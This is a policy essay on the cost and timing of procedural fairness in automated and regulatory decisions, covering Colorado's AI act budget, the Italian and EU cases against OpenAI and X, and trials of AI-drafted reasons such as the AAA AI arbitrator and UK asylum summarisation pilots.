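| I | A general explanation of common results, such as a web page | Only the time to write the page |
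| II | An individual explanation of a refusal, on request | 17 hours |
| III and IV | An individual explanation with every refusal | 333 hours |

Moving from Level II to Level III requires 20 times as much writing in this example, because the department must also explain decisions to the 950 people who would not have asked. Some of them would not have cared, but others had good grounds for an appeal without knowing it, and they would not receive an explanation that is given only on request. Moving to Level III makes sense if many people are in this second group or if they lose something important.

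The government has since amended the directive and added detail on what an explanation should contain, but departments still spend more on procedure where a mistake would do more harm, which is close to what follows from Posner's method. At the two highest levels, a person must also make the final decision, which will often cost more than the explanation.

The department fills in its own questionnaire, which is the obvious weakness. Rosa's agency might describe the effect of refusing her a heating allowance as brief and reversible, since she can apply again next month. She might answer that a month without heating in a Canadian winter isn't trivial, and that a later payment can't undo it. Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

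Scaling by stakes also assumes that the stakes are similar for everyone affected. A late payment of 200 dollars may annoy one claimant and cause another to miss the rent. A rule based on requests accounts for that difference better, because the people hurt most have the strongest reason to ask, but it works much worse for people who cannot read the letter.

### Rebuilding Colorado's estimate

Officials usually estimate the cost of a new duty by multiplying the number of cases by the hours each one takes and the hourly cost of the staff. Colorado's budget for its new act can be taken apart in this way, although it covers only what the state itself expected to spend. McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*, reported that new information from the Department of Law had more than halved the amount required for the 2026–27 financial year. Assuming a working year of 2,080 hours, the calculation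 runs as follows:

| Step | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a full-time post | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hours in a year | 1,664 | 832 |
| Money required | $100,403 | $46,190 |
| Implied cost per hour | $60 | $56 |
| Cases possible at 20 hours each | 83 | 41 |

The 20 hours per case is the only invented figure. The act does not give an expected number of complaints, so the last row shows how many investigations the budget would cover. If each took 20 hours and the staff did nothing else, the money would pay for about 41 statewide. The act is in force for only half of that financial year, and a court order may delay enforcement further, so the early budget may be enough. But it would cover only a small share of the investigations needed if every lender and large employer in Colorado generated even one serious complaint.

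The state could keep its own cost this low because companies do most of the work the law requires. Colorado's rulemaking process did not automatically require an estimate of the companies' larger cost. Anyone could ask for a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the draft's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules may affect companies' costs more than the act does. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) argued that the August draft would require much more from companies than the two statutes suggested.

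On the company's side of the calculation, suppose a lender uses a scoring tool to refuse 20,000 people a year, and its staff cost $60 an hour. These figures are also invented.

| Task | Cases | Hours each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing the notice, once | – | 400 in total | $24,000 |
| Answering requests for information (5%) | 1,000 | 0.25 | $15,000 |
| Human review (2%) | 400 | 1.5 | $36,000 |
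| Total in the first year | | | $75,000 |

This comes to $3.75 per refusal. The cost depends heavily on how many people ask for a review, which nobody knows before the law takes effect. If 10% ask instead of 2%, the reviews cost $180,000 and the total rises to $219,000. A lender could also reduce requests by making the form hard to find. A forecast based on that lender's experience would then underestimate the cost of the right to a review.

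The calculation leaves out the benefit to applicants. Suppose reviewers change 15% of the decisions they look at, and are right each time. They then correct 60 refusals for $36,000, or $600 each. The reviews are worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than $600 of harm on average. A mortgage applicant would probably lose more than that, and somebody refused a small store card would probably lose less. If a reviewer also finds that the tool treats back payments as regular income, the lender can correct the fault for later applicants, which lowers the cost per corrected error.

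Waiting time is also missing, and it is easy to miscount. If every review takes the full 45 days, the 400 applicants wait a total of 18,000 days. Most of them would have been refused anyway, so they lose little by waiting unless they put off applying elsewhere. The clearest loss falls on the 60 people who should have had the loan from the start, who wait a total of 2,700 days. A faster review would reduce their loss, but if reviews were abolished to save time, they would never get the loan from this lender.

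Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on the act's enforcement, including the number of cases he brings and the number of businesses he gives time to correct a violation. The report does not have to include how many people asked for a human review, how long they waited or how often the reviewer changed the decision. Without those numbers, nobody can check the lender's $75,000 figure.

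## Case histories of regulators acting against technology companies

Many people who receive an unfavorable automated decision never ask for a review, so it matters a lot whether regulators act against companies directly. Before fining a company, a regulator normally has to set out its accusations, let the company see the evidence and reply, and then give full reasons. The company can afford far better lawyers than the people affected by its decisions can, and it can challenge the fine in court. Official documents from two European cases, one against OpenAI in Italy and one against X in Brussels, give dates for nearly all of these steps.

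### Italy's ban and fine for ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press. On 30 March its president, acting alone, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records the authority's concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had shown no legal basis for training its models on that data. The authority was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

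OpenAI had no chance to reply before the order was issued. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect when the company received it and allowed 20 days for a response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority ratified its president's order on 8 April. Three days later, the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions.

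Seven of the Garante's requirements were due by 30 April. They included a notice about how OpenAI trains its models, a form for objecting to this use of personal data, and an age question at sign-up. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met all seven, and the Garante let ChatGPT return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI changed its practices within 29 days of the order, which the Garante had issued without a hearing.

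A condition that depended on further agreement worked less well. OpenAI had to run an information campaign and agree on its contents with the Garante first. It bought newspaper space and gave an interview without that agreement, and the Garante objected three days later. This became one of the charges in a second, much slower procedure to decide whether to punish OpenAI.

| Measure | What OpenAI could say beforehand | What happened to it |
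|---|---|---|
| Urgent ban, 30 March 2023 | Nothing | The Garante ratified it, then suspended it |
| Nine conditions, 11 April 2023 | It had written to the Garante and offered to cooperate | OpenAI met most of them, and ChatGPT returned |
| €15 million fine and a six-month campaign, 2 November 2024 | A written defence and an oral hearing | A court annulled both |

The Garante announced the fine in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged it. Rome's civil court suspended the fine in return for a guarantee of the full amount, then annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). This measure involved the most procedure of the three and was the only one a court overturned, but for a reason unrelated to the hearing or the explanation.

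Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante sent its charges, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent the Irish authority the files on violations that were still going on and kept the files on those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case, because a change of base can shift responsibility to another authority until a final decision has been made.

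Three of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge alleged missing or inadequate reasons, but the court did not rule on any of them. It also didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The case is therefore no evidence of whether full reasons protect a decision. It also doesn't show that the urgent ban was lawful, because OpenAI asked this court to annul only the fine and the campaign. A company that can resume service in four weeks by publishing notices has little reason to spend years challenging the ban in court.

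### The Commission's fine for X

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. It opened its investigation of X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three violations. X's blue checkmarks misled users about whether it had verified an account, its archive of advertisements was hard to search, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

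None of these three is mainly about AI. In March 2024 the Commission had also asked X about the risks of content made by generative AI, but those questions belonged to a fourth case that the decision does not cover. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the wider investigation was still open in January 2026. That month the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok, X's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Splitting the case let the Commission finish the simpler part before resolving the AI questions.

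The Commission sent X its preliminary findings, which are the formal charges, on 12 July 2024. X had a right to see the evidence behind them. On 1 August, a day after a specific request from X's lawyers, the Commission handed over every document that the findings cited. It put the rest of the file, about 3,800 documents, in a *data room*, where only outside advisers bound to secrecy could read them.

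The room was open from nine to six for five working days and had four laptops. If advisers had used all four without a break, they would have had just under three minutes for each document. X complained about this, about officials watching its lawyers work, and about two laptops that crashed. The Commission answered that the advisers could have asked for more days but did not.

The data room saved time by limiting who could take part. In a competition case, the Commission has to remove business secrets before the company or its lawyers can see a document. Here only five of the 3,800 documents contained redactions, so the Commission avoided most of that work and the advisers saw more than they otherwise would have. But X's own engineers, who might have spotted a technical mistake, could not see anything that the findings did not cite.

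X's lawyers asked for more documents on 9 August. The Commission released 33 documents three weeks later and refused nearly everything else on 20 September. It also extended the deadline for X's reply twice, from 9 August to 5 September and then to 26 September.

X.AI Holdings, which became X's parent company in March 2025, has since gone to court. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight grounds. In one, the company argues that the Commission denied it full access to the file and relied on undisclosed evidence. In another, it argues in part that the Commission did not give adequate reasons for the fine. If either succeeds, this case will provide much better evidence than the Italian one of whether weak procedure gets decisions overturned.

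### Where the time went

The dates divide each case into three stages:

| Stage | OpenAI in Italy | X at the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, up to the formal charges | 302 days | 207 days |
| The company's defence | 76 days | 76 days |
| From the end of the defence to the decision | 205 days | 435 days |
| Total | 583 days | 718 days |

The count for the Italian case starts with the urgent ban, and the count for the Commission's case starts with its formal opening. But the Commission had sent X a first letter of questions 104 days before that opening and a formal request for information 67 days before it. The two defences happened to last equally long, and took up 13% of the Italian case and 11% of the Commission's.

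The regulators also spent part of the investigation stage waiting for the companies to answer questions. OpenAI took 45 days to answer each of the Garante's two sets of questions. The Garante sent the second set 140 days after receiving the first answer, and in that time it was also dealing with OpenAI over the campaign and age checks. X was answering questions relevant to the three decided cases for 115 of the 207 days before the Commission issued its preliminary findings. X's last answer arrived nine days before those findings, so Commission staff must have written most of them while still collecting evidence.

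The Commission's final 435 days are the hardest to explain. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its reply, and the Commission said it was still investigating. X's owners then reorganised the company, which led to more questions in June. Footnotes in the decision show that staff checked web pages in February 2025 and again on 21 November, two weeks before the fine. Some drafting evidently continued until the end, but the decision does not break down the 435 days into time spent on writing, legal checks, approval by senior officials, and other cases. Neither this decision nor the Italian one gives staff hours.

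The length of the decision allows a crude estimate. Judging by the table of contents, about 80 of its 181 pages set out or answer X's arguments. If all 435 days had been spent on drafting and every page had taken equally long, those 80 pages would have taken about 190 days. Adding the 76 days of the defence gives roughly 270 days, or 37% of the case. The real share is probably between 11% and 37%, because a careful regulator would have had to deal with many of the same objections even if X had never raised them.

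The Italian dates also show that skipping the hearing would not have been enough for the Garante to keep control of the case. It had to decide before 15 February 2024. If it had still needed 205 days to reach a decision without hearing a defence, it would have had to finish investigating by 25 July 2023, more than two months before it sent OpenAI the second set of questions.

### Full reasons that few people could read

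X received the Commission's 181-page decision in December 2025, but other platforms, researchers and users could not read it at first. *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a committee of the US Congress obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in late January. The Commission released it some months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* notes that the Commission still keeps most of its evidence confidential, including its requests for information.

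In Italy, Garante Privacy has temporarily removed the annulled decision from its website. When a regulator writes a long explanation and then keeps it private, the ruling loses much of its effect on later conduct, which is what Kaplow valued in a ruling. Publishing a version without business secrets takes some extra work, but very little compared with the two years the case had already taken.

### The Commission's powers over AI developers

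Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT). It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

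A developer's procedural rights depend on what the Commission wants to do. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response under Article 101, much as it did with X. For other measures, Article 94 applies the rules of EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

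Ten working days is two weeks, whereas X's defence lasted 76 days. But ten working days is a minimum, and such periods can be extended. X's first deadline was 25 days after it received the findings, and this was extended to 73. A developer that has to explain test results for a large model will probably ask for extensions too, and refusing them would give it an argument to use in court.

The Commission's powers over AI are too new to have produced a case record like X's. If the Commission had opened a case on the first day it held them and moved as fast as it did against X, it would issue preliminary findings in late February 2027 and a decision in July 2028. A developer could release several new models in that time, so the Commission's power to act before a hearing may matter more for AI than its power to fine.

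### A time limit for cross-border privacy cases

A new EU regulation also sets deadlines for data protection authorities that work together on a case. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints* (2025), and Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* explains that the regulation will cover only cases opened after that date.

An authority will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation. Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way* reports that complex cases can take up to 12 months more. Simple cases, in which the authorities cooperate under a shorter procedure, must be completed within 12 months. The lead authority must send the others a summary within three months of confirming that it is responsible for the case, so that they can object early.

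The same regulation gives the parties more rights. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* lists a right to receive preliminary findings and a right to be heard, both when an authority handles a complaint and when it investigates. Legislators evidently thought authorities could hear the parties more fully and still finish sooner.

The Garante's record suggests that meeting a 15-month limit is possible but tight. Its case took 583 days, which would have overrun the limit by about four months. Without any defence stage, the case would still have been about seven weeks late, so the Garante would have had to investigate or draft faster. The extension to 27 months would have covered both the Italian case and the Commission's case against X. If authorities use the extension routinely, the new deadlines may change very little.

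Early resolution is the quickest route under the regulation. If the company has already ended the alleged violation, the authority can close a complaint without a full procedure, although the complainant may object. Once OpenAI had published a privacy notice for ChatGPT, a regulator could have closed a complaint about the missing notice this way in about a month. OpenAI would then have faced no fine, and nobody would have ruled on whether its earlier conduct was lawful.

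### Interim orders, commitments and settlements

Regulators have several other ways to avoid a full decision, and each leaves something unsettled:

| Tool | What the regulator saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Interim order | A hearing beforehand, and full proof | Certainty that the order is right |
| Binding commitments | Proving a violation and writing a full decision | A fine and a ruling on the past |
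| Settlement | A contested hearing or trial | A tested ruling, and often an admission |
| Formal warning | Nearly all procedure | The power to make anyone comply |

An interim order moves the risk of error onto the company and its users. If the Garante had been wrong in March 2023, people in Italy would have lost ChatGPT for four weeks without good reason. The case for hearing a company only after a ban takes effect is strongest when the ban is short and the harm it may prevent is hard to undo. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, accepting a later hearing partly because the government could pay back the benefits it had withheld. Nobody repays a company for customers it loses during a ban, so the later hearing has to come quickly.

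A company can propose its own remedy by offering commitments. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a TikTok programme that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. TikTok gave up little, because it had already suspended the programme.

A second TikTok case is more comparable to X's. On the day it fined X, partly over X's archive of advertisements, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok about its own archive. That was 204 days after the preliminary findings against TikTok, compared with 511 days for X. Commitments shorten only the stage after preliminary findings, and the Commission had investigated TikTok for much longer before that stage, so the whole case still took 655 days, only about two months less than X's.

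Commitments can also fail if the company breaks its promise or the wording is vague, as the argument over OpenAI's campaign showed. The AI Act too allows binding commitments when a developer offers to reduce a *systemic risk*, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely. A promise to test models "adequately" would be slow to enforce, even if it were quick to agree, so the Commission would do better to spend an extra week naming the test and the date.

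Settlements can be less durable than court judgments. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The settlement order became final that December, and a year later the FTC, under new leadership, set it aside. No court had ruled on whether the original complaint was sound, so the FTC had no judgment to overcome.

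A warning is the mildest measure a regulator can take. Garante Privacy (2026) describes one it addressed to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make realistic fakes of other people's voices or bodies. The warning reaches far more people than the authority could hear individually, but they can ignore it until the authority brings a case.

### Are hearings worth the delay?

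Critics of long procedures can point out that the Garante's fine concerned OpenAI's practices up to 30 March 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the decision came 19 months later. The Commission makes a similar argument for its data room. It cites a 2024 order in a case about Amazon, in which the court warned that suspending parts of the Digital Services Act could delay achievement of the Act's aims by several years.

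Delay also gives a company time to change its legal structure. OpenAI's Irish base was recognised during the Italian procedure, and the Garante lost its fine as a result. X gained a new parent company, X.AI Holdings, after the preliminary findings, and the parent now argues that the Commission never properly notified it of the accusations. In that case, the long wait after one hearing may have made another necessary. Firms reorganise for many reasons, so neither company necessarily planned these effects.

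The opposing argument is that a regulator that skips the hearing will lose in court and have to start again. The Italian dates give an idea of how large that risk must be. Suppose a hearing adds d days to a case and an annulment wastes L days. The hearing then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of annulment by more than

d / L

The Garante's case lasted 1,084 days from the ban to the annulment. Assuming all of that time was wasted, a 76-day defence saves more time than it takes if it lowers the risk of annulment by more than 7 percentage points. If answering the company's arguments also took up 44% of the 205 days before the decision, an estimate based on the page count for X, the hearing took about 166 days in total and the threshold rises to 15 points. The threshold would be higher still if the Irish authority can reuse the evidence, because less of the time would then be lost.

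A hearing before a large fine would probably meet even the 15-point threshold easily. EU law guarantees the right to be heard and the right to reasons, and a court would very likely annul a €15 million fine imposed without either. The case for a hearing is much weaker when an order lasts only a few weeks, because the company may never challenge it and the regulator loses little if a court overturns it.

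The two arguments therefore mostly apply to different measures. A regulator can stop a dangerous practice first and hear the company within days, as the AI Act now allows, and keep the full procedure for punishment. However, a temporary ban could become permanent if the hearing is never held. A fixed expiry date would prevent that and put time pressure on the regulator as well as the company.

Shortening the Commission's own part of the full procedure would save more time than shortening the defence. Halving the Commission's last 435 days would have brought the decision on X forward by seven months, nearly three times as much as giving X no chance to reply.

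## AI systems that draft reasons and complaints: trials and early records

Drafting must have taken up part of the Commission's last 435 days on the X case. A language model can now produce a draft in minutes, but someone still has to check it against the file and take responsibility for it, so checking may use up much of the time saved. People can also use AI to find review bodies and write to them, which gives those bodies more cases to decide.

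### Thirty minutes of checking, or five

As an invented example, suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to write a statement of reasons without AI. With an AI system, she gets a draft in 5 minutes and spends 30 checking it against the file, which saves 25 minutes. If she cuts the check to 5 minutes, she saves 50 in total. Suppose also that 10 drafts in 100 contain a serious error, and that the long check catches 8 of them and the short one 3.

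| | Minutes per case | Minutes saved | Errors left per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 60 | – | 2 |
| AI draft, 30-minute check | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| AI draft, 5-minute check | 10 | 50 | 7 |

Over 100 cases, the shorter check saves about 42 more hours but misses five more errors. It therefore saves just over eight hours for each additional error, or about €330 if the officer's time costs €40 an hour. The shorter check is worthwhile only if an error does less than €330 worth of harm.

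The officer's manager sees the saved hours within a week, but the extra errors appear months later as appeals, or never appear because the people affected don't challenge them. An agency that judges the system by its output will therefore tend to move gradually towards the short check.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs arbitrations, in which the parties agree to accept the ruling of a private decision-maker. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that need only a documents-only review. Both must agree to use it. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

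1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each party can correct the summaries.
2. The AI summarises the whole case, with its main issues and a timeline, and the parties comment.
3. A human arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues.

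The parties thus do some of the checking themselves, and they are well placed to do it: a builder, for example, will notice at once if the AI has misread his invoice. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much of the reasoning the human arbitrator changed.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, and calls these early results. It gave almost the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025 before the system opened to the public, and attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system still had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The 2025 figures therefore come from the AAA's tests, not from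 real disputes.

The AAA has also said that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the reduction in the other claim. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* makes clear that these figures are a projection.

Even the projection looks optimistic under the system's own timetable. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the respondent has 10 business days to answer the claim. The claimant's submission, the response and the claimant's reply are then due at ten-day intervals. If the parties use all their time, about 44 days pass before the AI has a complete file, and faster drafting does not shorten the time each side needs to answer the other. An award within 30 days is possible only if the parties file early or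 the AAA starts counting later.

The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the administration and the human arbitrator. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour (an invented rate) and received the whole fee, the fee would cover just over six hours' work. That may be enough for a dispute over a few invoices, but it limits how carefully the arbitrator can check a large file. Mondaq also notes that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

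According to National Law Review, the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and this should help it with routine disputes. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA plans to extend the system to other types of dispute but considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. Drafts in those cases would also take the longest to check.

### Asylum interviews in the UK

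The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) provides better figures, though the tools tested help officials prepare decisions and do not write them. The evaluation covers two small pilots from 2024. One tool summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searched the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries and summarised what it found.

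| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers using the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Decision-makers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases recorded with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked each interview summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office does not report how long the checks took, so nobody can calculate the net saving. If the 23-minute saving applies only to cases that kept their summary, the average across all the summaries produced was about 21 minutes. If checking took longer than that per summary, it used more time than the summaries saved.

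Dropping the specialists would save their time, but about one case in eleven would then reach a decision-maker with a faulty summary, and she might not notice. Even among users of the summaries that passed the check, 23% were not fully confident in the information. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a cautious user would have to search 50 pages to confirm a date. The designers left out references to keep the pilot simple. Adding them would probably be the cheapest way to shorten the check without making it worse, and the AAA's system already cites the record in its draft awards.

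Reviewers who sampled the decisions found about the same quality with and without the tools. This is reassuring but weak evidence because the pilots were small and the department chose offices for their availability rather than their representativeness. Staff also recorded their own times. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample to judge value for money. In a 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use.

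Summaries may create legal risks too. EIN, a British immigration law website, reports a legal opinion that both tools "create new text" for the decision-maker rather than merely organising the sources. Its authors think this could help applicants challenge refusals. The Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* suggests how. A government minister who had to consider people's objections to a development on land they held sacred relied on a summary of those objections. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, quotes one judge's view that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice". If a British court took the same approach, the decision-maker would have to read the transcript anyway, and the 23-minute saving would be lost.

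### From three hours to five minutes

Pasquale describes a system that Nevada planned for unemployment benefit appeals. It would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and write the analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

At 250 words a minute, a referee who kept to the five-minute target could read 1,250 words. That is enough to read a short draft ruling and judge whether it makes sense, but not to check its accuracy against the transcript.

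A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, as in the US immigration appeals.

An error that the referee missed could be hard to correct later. Experts in the press reports that Pasquale cites warned that a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, so a claimant might lose because of a fact that no human had checked. They also feared that mistakes would add to the backlog of appeals.

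### An award based on cases that did not exist

In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because of the reasons he gave for it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. A supported housing provider had claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health body, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, he supported the dismissal by citing four court decisions that did not exist, an article that nobody could trace, and a real decision on an unrelated point.

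Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the invented sources were central to the arbitrator's legal reasoning. The court concluded that he had probably given up part of the job the parties had chosen him to do. It did not ban arbitrators from using AI or hold that every false citation invalidates an award. The court refused to consider whether he was right about the deadline, so it may have set aside a correct ruling because of the bad reasons given for it. The parties have to appoint a new arbitrator and start again, in a dispute that began in 2021.

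Looking up six sources would have taken perhaps an hour. The Italian court that annulled OpenAI's fine never reached the company's complaints about inadequate reasons, but in this case the decision was overturned because of its reasons alone. Although a single case cannot show how often this will happen, it does show that an unchecked draft can cost much more than one written by hand, and that brief, honest reasons would have been safer than long ones with false support. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that guidelines Quebec's courts issued in September let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not for reasoning, weighing evidence or deliberating.

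### Whose reasons are they?

Even a draft without factual mistakes may fail to explain the decision. If a referee has already decided to refuse a claim and asks a model to justify the refusal, it will write a plausible argument whether or not that argument matches her thinking. If the model also recommended the refusal, its text may not describe how it reached that result. Pasquale points out that generative AI is good at reproducing the wording of similar past rulings. He worries that officials under pressure to be productive will approve whatever it writes, and he wants the law to require them to think through the losing side's arguments themselves.

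Human reasons are arguably often no better than AI-drafted ones. Clerks draft judgments for judges, and officials paste in standard paragraphs. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* recalls that arbitrators have argued for years about secretaries who draft awards. In Spamann and Kloehn's experiment, federal judges wrote their own reasons but did not mention the defendant's character, which seems to have swayed them. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get good enough decisions at a tolerable cost.

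Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, whereas a language model only predicts the next word. Many people will find that distinction too philosophical to settle how a benefits office should work. A more practical difference is that a clerk might give a judge three draft decisions a day to read, while a model could supply a hundred in a morning. The judge can also ask the clerk whether she looked at the payroll record. The comparison with clerks therefore shows that human reasons are an imperfect standard, but it doesn't remove the worry about overloaded officials, because AI makes the overload worse.

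An AI draft may help Rosa challenge a refusal as well as a human one would, provided it gives the agency's actual ground for refusing her. It probably does much less to make the officer careful, and someone who thinks officials owe Rosa reasons as a matter of respect may feel that nobody has given her any.

An agency could test how closely its staff read drafts by inserting a known error into a few of them, counting how many officers approve them, and correcting the letters before they go out. Samaha has reservations about audits of thoughtfulness because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define. Planted errors avoid most of the problem of definition. They would also show how many errors a 30-minute check and a 5-minute check catch, which would replace the invented figures in the worked example.

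### More complaints to answer

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration by EU institutions, handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024. Her office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who want help with the EU administration. Complainants have also used AI to help write their complaints, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*.

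| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints handled | 2,264 | 3,490 |
| Within the Ombudsman's powers | 875 | 1,241 |
| Outside them | 1,389 | 2,249 |
| Inquiries opened after a complaint | 411 | 480 |
| Such inquiries closed | 421 | 398 |
| Average length of an inquiry | 168 days | 150 days |

The European Ombudsman's office has not measured how much of the increase in complaints AI caused. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) records that the office also ran a publicity campaign for its 30th anniversary and that visits to its website rose by about two-thirds. The Ombudsman had no power to investigate about 70% of the additional complaints. But 366 more people than in the previous year brought a complaint she could investigate, and some of them might never have found her otherwise.

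The shorter average inquiry may overstate how easily the office coped, because it presumably covers only closed inquiries, and the office opened 82 more than it closed. The strain was clearer in its fast-track procedure for disputes over access to documents. The office aims to give an assessment within 40 working days, but did so in only 29% of the fast-track cases that it opened and assessed in 2025. It blamed mainly the rise in complaints, together with some complex and novel cases.

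Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, rose from 555 to 2,725 in the same year. The Supervisor linked the increase to AI and other automated tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible (Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*). In Belgium, AI has created a new kind of dispute. Some people ask a chatbot about their pension, find that its answer differs from the pension service's, and turn to the Pensions Ombudsman because they no longer trust the service (European Pensions' *'New development' as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*).

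Growth on this scale can cancel the time saved on drafting. In the worked example, an AI draft with a full check reduced the work per case from 60 minutes to 35. If the number of cases then rises by 54%, as it did at the Ombudsman's office, the total work equals 54 minutes per original case, and growth of 71% would eliminate the saving. If cases multiplied by 4.9, as they did at the Data Protection Supervisor, staff would have to spend only about 12 minutes on each case to keep their old workload, which leaves 7 for the check. A review body could then end up using the short check without anyone having decided to.

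This overstates the problem when most of the new complaints are inadmissible, because staff can reject those quickly. But when a body is already near capacity, even a small net increase in work can make the wait much longer, as the queueing model shows.

The Ombudsman's office has responded partly by trying to reduce misdirected complaints. It recruited an AI officer and set up a taskforce, which Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) describes as part of that effort. During 2025 it also stopped accepting most complaints by email and sent people to an online form that explains what the Ombudsman can investigate. By the office's own count, the share of complaints within the Ombudsman's powers was 60% higher after the change than before it, although the share for the whole year fell from 39% to 36%. Staff also spend less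 time sorting and registering emails. The form could deter some people with good complaints, so the office still offers help to anyone who cannot use it.
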